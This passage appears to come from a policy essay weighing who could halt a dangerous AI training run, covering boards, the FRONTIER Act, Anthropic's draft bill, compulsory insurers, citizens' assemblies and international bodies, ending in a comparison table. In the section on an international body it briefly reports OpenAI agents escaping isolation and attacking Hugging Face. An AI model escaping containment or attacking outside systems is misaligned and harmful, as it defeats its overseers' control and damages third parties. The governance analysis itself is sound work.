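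Charlie Bullock of LawAI judged Anthropic's draft less harshly. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He praised its rules on evaluators' access to information but criticized the lack of government licensing for evaluators, because they might compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audit. In the example, a weak evaluator could stop the process at its first step.

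### How someone could abuse a power to halt

Anthropic has reason to fear an administration that can stop it at will. In 2025 it angered White House officials by lobbying against pre-emption (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). Its dispute with the Defense Department and the export controls followed in 2026. Even if officials had good safety reasons for the controls, the threat of another order could give them leverage over the company in unrelated disputes.

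Wiblin accepts that hostile officials might use a broad power to demand political favours while ignoring dangerous research. Bullock thinks the power to order emergency shutdowns is among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. A president could also halt every developer except a loyal one, giving that company the exclusive access to advanced AI that Davidson and colleagues fear. Wiblin thinks the most dangerous arrangement is for the same people to control AI companies, the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He would therefore leave some of the power with states, which have no comparable forces.

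Abuse of this kind is part of what Cremer and Kemp call "response risk", the danger of emergency measures. But giving no one the power to halt training is also dangerous, because it leaves the decision to the managers in the example, who have interests of their own. A law could limit abuse by letting an official stop a model but not decide how the company uses it, and by requiring the official to publish reasons. It could also let an emergency order take effect at once but expire within a few days unless a judge approved it. A mistaken order would then delay training by a few days. An official could still threaten repeated orders, so the judge would need to be able to block a second one based on the same evidence.

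### Insurers

A law could also require developers to buy insurance before training their most capable models. An insurer that thought a training run too dangerous could then stop it by refusing cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers can act as private regulators, because they can inspect a company, set conditions and charge more for greater risk. But insurance gives a company less reason to be careful, since the insurer pays for the damage, so it makes the public safer only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect.

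The paper concludes that this would be most likely with a single specialized insurer covering a few large developers against catastrophic risks only. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, so it would have a reason to want its rivals strictly inspected. The law should forbid pure captives, insurers that companies set up to cover only themselves. Ordinary competition between insurers could make supervision worse, because insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. The paper's author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

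Higher premiums alone might not stop the training run. On a $2 billion policy, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that uses up the whole policy justifies a premium of about $2 million. If the insurer believed the worried staff and raised its estimate to 1 in 10, the premium would rise to $200 million, which a large developer might pay. To stop the run, the insurer would have to refuse cover, but its losses would be capped at $2 billion however many people died. A mutual's owners might also agree that a risk was acceptable because they all wanted to train similar models.

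### Citizens' assemblies

Cremer and Kemp, who favour citizens' assemblies, borrow a definition of an elite as a decision-making group that would be unlikely to result from picking people at random from the population. An assembly avoids forming an elite by choosing ordinary people at random to hear evidence and make recommendations. Its members have no campaign donors or shares to protect, but they depend on whoever selects and briefs the witnesses.

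Citizens' assemblies are too slow to stop a particular training run. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens discussed abortion over five weekends and made its recommendations in April 2017, but the referendum that followed did not take place until May 2018. An assembly could be more useful before an emergency, by recommending how much risk a developer may impose on the public and who should have the power to halt it. A legislature would still have to turn those recommendations into law.

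### An international body

If one country halts a developer, a rival abroad may carry on. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, for the most advanced AI. The agency can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council but cannot close a plant. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, could each veto a Security Council order against their own companies.

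Mehta suggests regulating AI as banks are regulated, without a world regulator. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, an international committee in Basel wrote stricter banking standards, which national regulators then applied. Under an AI version, countries would share reports of danger, and systems would need stronger safeguards as they became more capable. To estimate how much damage a system could do, Mehta would use the formula *C × A × R*, where *C* is the computing used to train it, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach. *A* and *R* would each be scored from 0 to 1.

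Reach (*R*) would be hard to judge, because a model running in isolation could escape. Suppose *C* is 100, *A* is 0.9 and *R* is 0.01 because the model is isolated, which gives a score of 0.9. If the model escaped and *R* rose to 0.5, the score would be 45, fifty times as high. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated before they attacked Hugging Face. Mehta therefore sets a minimum *R* for highly capable models, but the scheme is an untested proposal that would begin as a voluntary pilot. Even with agreed standards, each government would have to enforce them against its own companies.

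### The candidates compared

The table applies the four questions to a training run that is about to continue. The speeds are rough judgements because most of these powers are new or don't exist yet.

| Who might stop it | Would they know? | Do they have the power? | How fast? | Whose interest do they serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | If managers or staff tell them | Yes | Hours or days | The company's owners and its stated mission |
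| US government under current law | Mostly if insiders tell it | Doubtful for training; it has restricted public use | Days, once it decides | The president and voters |
| State attorneys general | Partly, through subpoenas | Only with a court order | Weeks or months | State voters |
| European Commission | For models meant for its market | Over sales in the EU only | Weeks or months | EU members and residents |
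| Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act | Through verifiers and incident reports | Yes, if Congress passes it | Days | The president and voters |
| Commerce Secretary and judge under Anthropic's draft | Through evaluators | Yes, for 45 days at a time, if Congress passes it | As fast as the court | The president and voters, with a judge as a check |
| Compulsory insurer | Through its own inspections | By refusing cover, if the law requires it | Days, if the policy allows | Its owners |
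| Citizens' assembly | Through witnesses | No, it can only recommend | Months | A cross-section of the public |
| International body | If governments allow inspections | Only through governments | Slow, unless they agree on rules beforehand | Its member states |
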